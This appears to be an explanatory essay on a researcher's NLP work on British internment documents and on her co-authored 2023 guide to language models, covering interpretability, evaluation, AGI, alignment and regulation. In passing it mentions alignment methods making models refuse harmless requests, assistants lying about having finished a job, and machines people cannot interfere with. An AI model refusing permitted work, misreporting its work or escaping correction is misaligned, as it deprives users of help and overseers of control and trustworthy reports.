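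A second collaboration led to "Troubles in Text", which Dreier, Serrano, Gade and Smith published in *The Journal of Politics* in 2025. It concerns how governments rationalise abuses of rights, and whether NLP can recognise those rationalisations in official documents. Its case study is Britain's internment of people without trial in Northern Ireland in the early 1970s. The Oppression Resistance Lab, a research group, lists the paper under an earlier title in *Northern Ireland*, its account of the wider project.

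According to the grant abstract on Grantome, the British government interned 1,874 Irish Catholics who had not been convicted of anything and subjected up to fourteen of them to the "five techniques" of torture. The project drew on 8,430 declassified pages of the prime minister's security correspondence from 1969 to 1974. In these files, officials justified the policy to one another, and the researchers planned to compare those justifications with what the government told the public.

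Dreier led an early stage of the computational work at the University of Washington. According to *British Justifications for Internment without Trial*, a report from the university's data science centre, the eScience Institute, researchers first read the documents, marking and classifying every justification by hand. They then trained classifiers to reproduce those categories, starting with simple ones based only on which words appeared in a passage and how often.

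Classifiers that decided whether a justification belonged to a given category were right 75–90% of the time for the most prominent categories. The best classifier that chose among six categories was right about 43% of the time, and an early neural network was right only about 30% of the time on new passages. These are preliminary results, not those of the 2025 article. The higher figures are also less impressive than they look, because a program that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time for a category that covers a fifth of the justifications. The classifiers were also sorting passages that people had already identified as justifications, which is easier than finding them among thousands of pages.

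Links between words and labels play a different role here than in SNLI. The eScience Institute reports that the researchers learned something about the categories from the words most associated with each one. Some of these links may reflect how officials argued, but others could be accidents of the archive. For example, one official might have written most of the memos that used a certain argument, and the classifier might have learned that official's favourite phrases. Measuring accuracy on more pages from the same archive would not distinguish the two kinds of link, so someone who knows the documents has to check.

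The digitised text of the Northern Ireland archive also contained many errors, omissions and duplicates. *Assessing the Applicability of Natural Language Processing to Traditional Social Science Methodology* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with US presidential directives, where stamps and other marks on 53 of 404 documents hindered the software much more than the human analysts. Despite the errors in the Northern Ireland archive, when Dreier's team trained a program on it to represent words based on the words that appear near them, the program placed Brian Faulkner, Northern Ireland's prime minister, close to other politicians involved in the events, including the Irish prime minister Jack Lynch.

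Serrano's March 2025 talk at Lafayette on using biased language models drew on this kind of collaboration. According to the announcement in Lafayette Today, she would describe a past project with qualitative researchers who studied power and political violence, and how the team's approach changed. The announcement does not name the project, but the description closely matches her work with Dreier and Gade.

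## Published positions on language models, alignment and regulation

*Language Models: A Guide for the Perplexed* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) is Serrano's fullest statement of opinion about language models, and its views are shared by their two co-authors. Published a year after ChatGPT appeared, it explains to general readers how such systems work and what to make of the claims about them. All three writers thought that most existing explanations were either extremely technical or promotional material from the companies selling the products. Serrano had already done some of this explaining in person, since the University of Washington (2023) lists them as a facilitator of a spring 2023 panel where academics discussed ChatGPT.

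Some of the authors' advice has held up much better than the rest.

### Black boxes and hidden data

Serrano and colleagues call the transformer a black box, but they find the finished network more obscure than the procedure used to train it. Mathematicians understand that procedure very well for some kinds of problem, and it works surprisingly well on others too. As far as Serrano and her colleagues knew, nobody had a useful intuition about how to set any one of the network's billions of adjustable numbers. Nor could anyone say how much of the recent progress came from more data, larger models or the transformer's design. Separating these causes would require training many models, at an estimated cost of millions of dollars each.

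Later research has made the description of language models as black boxes out of date for some behaviours, though it is still right for most. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity inside the network that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the equivalent for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is much better evidence than a highlighted word, because the researchers changed a suspected cause and got the effect they expected. But the method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it did not explain how the network computes its attention weights. The 2026 study of a transformer trained on number theory also identified what the network had learned, but for one narrow problem.

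They also argue that knowing a model means knowing its training data, because a model does best on requests that resemble text in that data. They suggest asking a chatbot for a campaign to advertise a very specific product to an unlikely group of customers. The grammar will probably be fine and the ideas generic, since the training data includes plenty of advertising but almost nothing about that combination. The same request in a language with less text online will probably get a worse answer.

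Companies often keep their training data secret, which makes a language model's impressive answers hard to interpret. If the question and its answer were in the data, a good answer is weak evidence that the model can handle questions it hasn't seen.

Publishing the training data would help less than this argument implies. A colleague of the authors estimated that reading a modern training set would take thousands of years. Automatic filters for "high-quality" text can favour writing typical of richer or more educated people, so readers learn little from being told that the data was "filtered for quality". In Serrano's study of lexical bias, the researchers had all the training data but still could not remove the bias from most of the models.

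*Language Models: A Guide for the Perplexed* (2023), by Serrano, Zander Brumbaugh and Noah A. Smith, advises readers to ask why people in a public debate say what they say. The same question applies to its authors. Smith co-directs OLMo, whose developers publish their training data, so he has a professional interest in openness, though the project also shows that openness is possible. The guide said there was no straightforward, affordable way to link a model's output to particular training documents. *OLMoTrace* (Liu et al., 2025) partly changed that with a tool that searches OLMo's training data for passages matching an answer word for word. A match doesn't prove that the passage influenced the answer.

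### Scores and checks

The standard score for a language model is perplexity, which measures how much the actual next words in a text "surprise" it. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A perfect predictor would score 1, and higher scores are worse.

Such an average can hide differences between models. In an invented example, two models are tested only on the words "Congress" and "1776" in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. One model gives each word a probability of 0.5. The other gives "Congress" 0.8 and "1776" 0.3125. Each pair of probabilities multiplies to 0.25, so both models have a perplexity of 2, although the second is better at predicting the stock phrase and worse at predicting the date.

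Serrano and colleagues object to averaging scores over hundreds of tasks, because people use chatbots for thousands of purposes that bear little resemblance to researchers' tests, and one number can't describe a system with so many possible behaviours. They want users to help design the tests. They also hoped that developers would tailor training data to different communities instead of assuming that one large model would suit everyone. The strongest models are still general-purpose ones from a few large companies.

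Single scores are more useful than this criticism implies. Serrano and her co-authors also report that as models' perplexity fell, their results on many other tasks improved. A score can therefore be a reasonable sign of progress in the field even if it is a poor guide for a hospital choosing software to summarise patients' records.

Their most practical advice is never to take a model's output at face value. A model stores patterns from its training data rather than looking up facts in it, so it can write fluent but false text when it has few relevant patterns to draw on. It can also repeat false claims that were common in the data, such as that vaccines cause autism. A judge fined two American lawyers who used ChatGPT in early 2023 to prepare a court filing that cited cases it had invented, complete with judges and parties.

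Chatbots now often search the web and link to the pages they find, which makes their answers easier to check. But the authors also wanted to know which training texts had influenced a given answer, and links to web pages don't show that.

The advice to "always check" works best when there is something independent to check against, such as a court database, where the lawyers could have looked up each case in a few minutes. Checking is harder for someone who asks a medical question because they don't know the answer. They may judge the response by how well it reads, as many participants did in the study of human judges.

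### Textual mimicry and a new theorem

Serrano and her co-authors recommend keeping a clear head about new developments by remembering that a language model predicts text word by word, and by imagining which uses best suit "textual mimicry". They do not claim that models only copy, and they say in a footnote that researchers still have to work out the line between copying and generalising.

The 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP are a hard case for this advice. VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s, concerns how many arithmetic steps certain calculations need. For a square grid of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. On larger grids both are sums of a huge number of products, but the determinant has a shortcut whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. Proving VP ≠ VNP means proving that the permanent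 has no such shortcut. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs written by AI on November 23, 2026.

Nobody had proved the theorem before, so the models had no proof to copy. A reader in 2023 who thought of language models as mimics would hardly have expected them to prove it.

I think the problem is that "predicts the next word" describes a task but doesn't clearly limit what a network may learn in order to do it.

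Serrano and her co-authors similarly note that a model needs some knowledge of history to continue a sentence with "1776". Training has also moved beyond imitation, as developers now reward models for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check them.

The paper's other advice holds up better here. Because the problem was unsolved, there was no worry that the models had already seen the final answer, as with a leaked exam paper. Both companies also supplied versions of their proofs for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, so nobody had to trust the models' fluent prose.

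### The argument over general intelligence

Serrano and colleagues treat the question of whether language models are intelligent as largely separate from practical concerns. Some AI companies have made artificial general intelligence (AGI) their goal, but there is no agreed test for it, so Serrano and colleagues advise readers to understand the term as "a marketing device", like "fresh" for a detergent or "luxurious" for a car. They add that not all researchers and developers are trying to build AGI, and that some are much more interested in tools that extend what people can do.

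The best argument for their view is that fluency in a language model is not a reliable sign of the abilities that usually accompany it in people. A person who writes fluently about case law can usually also tell a real case from an invented one, so people learn to infer one ability from the other. That inference fails for language models, as the two lawyers discovered. The authors also cite the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who said in a 2023 lecture that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only many capabilities that no single agent can maximise together. If Gopnik is right, a customer would learn very little about what a system can do from an announcement that it has reached AGI. Without an agreed test, nobody could prove the announcement false.

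AGI lacks an agreed test, but so do many useful concepts, including interpretability. Researchers can define AGI and then decide what evidence would count, as Serrano's dissertation advises for hypotheses about models. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition is vague in borderline cases, but it clearly excludes a pocket calculator. A loosely defined goal can also direct a great deal of money and research, which makes "marketing device" a poor description of it.

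Serrano and her coauthors also say that one demonstrated capability should never count as evidence of broader ones, which goes too far. Their own observation about perplexity is a counterexample, since models that improved at one task also improved at many others. It would be safer to say that such evidence is weak for any particular job. Their recommendation to test a model on the specific task it is needed for is sound whichever side is right about AGI.

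### Alignment as customization

The authors' examples of alignment are mostly everyday ones, such as keeping a model from producing obscene text, from helping someone build a bomb or from giving medical advice without a warning. Developers can filter the output or use a second model to pick the politest of several answers. They can also ask people which of two answers they prefer and use those choices to adjust the network, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. All of these methods can make a model so strict that it refuses harmless requests.

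In discussing whose preferences developers should use, Serrano and colleagues quote the social scientist Alondra Nelson, who pointed out in 2023 that civilisations have argued over values for millennia. They conclude that adjusting a finished model is "a kind of customization" and does not build "human values" into it. Only a few companies could make such adjustments in 2023, so those companies were choosing whose preferences to use.

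"Customization" is a good description of decisions about tone or politics, where one company's preferences could easily pass for everyone's. It is less helpful where people mostly agree. Few users want an assistant to lie about having finished a job, and the difficulty is getting the model to behave reliably. The paper traces the idea of alignment to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about giving a purpose to a machine that people cannot effectively interfere with. That worry about control would remain even if everyone shared the same values. "Customization" also suggests that customers get what they ordered, which Serrano's experiments on biased data give reason to doubt.

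### Regulation, then and now

On regulation, the authors argue that the realistic question is which forms would be beneficial, since companies already have to decide how their models behave. The argument works only because they count a company's own rules as regulation. It does not settle the harder political question of whether governments should overrule companies' decisions.

They also warn that rules will quickly become outdated unless they focus on broad concepts such as harm reduction and safe uses. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold for the computing power used in training, above which some uses of a model might count as a risk. They expected the government to revise the threshold as computers improved. President Trump instead revoked the whole order when he took office in January 2025, before anyone could see how well the threshold would age, so the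 order is not a real test of their warning.

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their uses. Serrano and her co-authors wrote in 2023 that the sudden popularity of ChatGPT had "effectively upended" most of the Act. That was too pessimistic, since legislators kept the risk categories and added rules for general-purpose models. The Act came into force in August 2024. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

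The EU has already amended its AI Act, which supports the authors' view that AI laws become outdated quickly. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned apps that create fake nude images of people. The postponed duties are the ones that depend on how people use a system, and the new ban targets a specific harm that the original prohibitions left out, so legislators evidently have to revise rules based on uses and harms too. A computing threshold may become outdated sooner, but a developer can tell before release whether it applies.

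The other legal issue the authors raised was training data. Japan had given developers broad freedom to train on copyrighted work in 2018, while artists and the picture agency Getty Images were suing the makers of image generators. The authors wondered whether such lawsuits would make companies more secretive. The AI Act, by contrast, now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but researchers would need much more detail to check whether an exam question had leaked into the data.

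### What Serrano has said alone

Serrano has made few individual public remarks, and most concern teaching. In Lafayette Magazine's *The generative generation*, which appeared around the time Serrano joined the college in 2024, they compared the reaction to ChatGPT with the earlier reaction to Google Search. They said one difference is that Google identifies its sources, while nothing requires ChatGPT to do so. Serrano did not want teachers to suspect every essay. They said that if students hand in essays written by ChatGPT, "something has already gone wrong in the educational process", and that teachers should rethink their assignments and explain what students are meant to learn and why.

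Serrano lists a summer 2025 keynote at the Pennsylvania regional conference of Digital Collegium, an association for people who do digital work in higher education. Lafayette College hosted the conference on June 25 and invited programmers, marketers, designers, writers and managers. No title, abstract or recording of the talk is readily available, so its argument is unknown.

General searches turned up no public statement by Serrano on catastrophic risk from AI or on an AI takeover. The 2023 guide quotes the journalist Kevin Roose on sceptics who suspect AI companies of stoking fear to promote their products. Serrano and colleagues use the quotation to show why readers should consider a speaker's motives, but do not say whether they agree with the sceptics.
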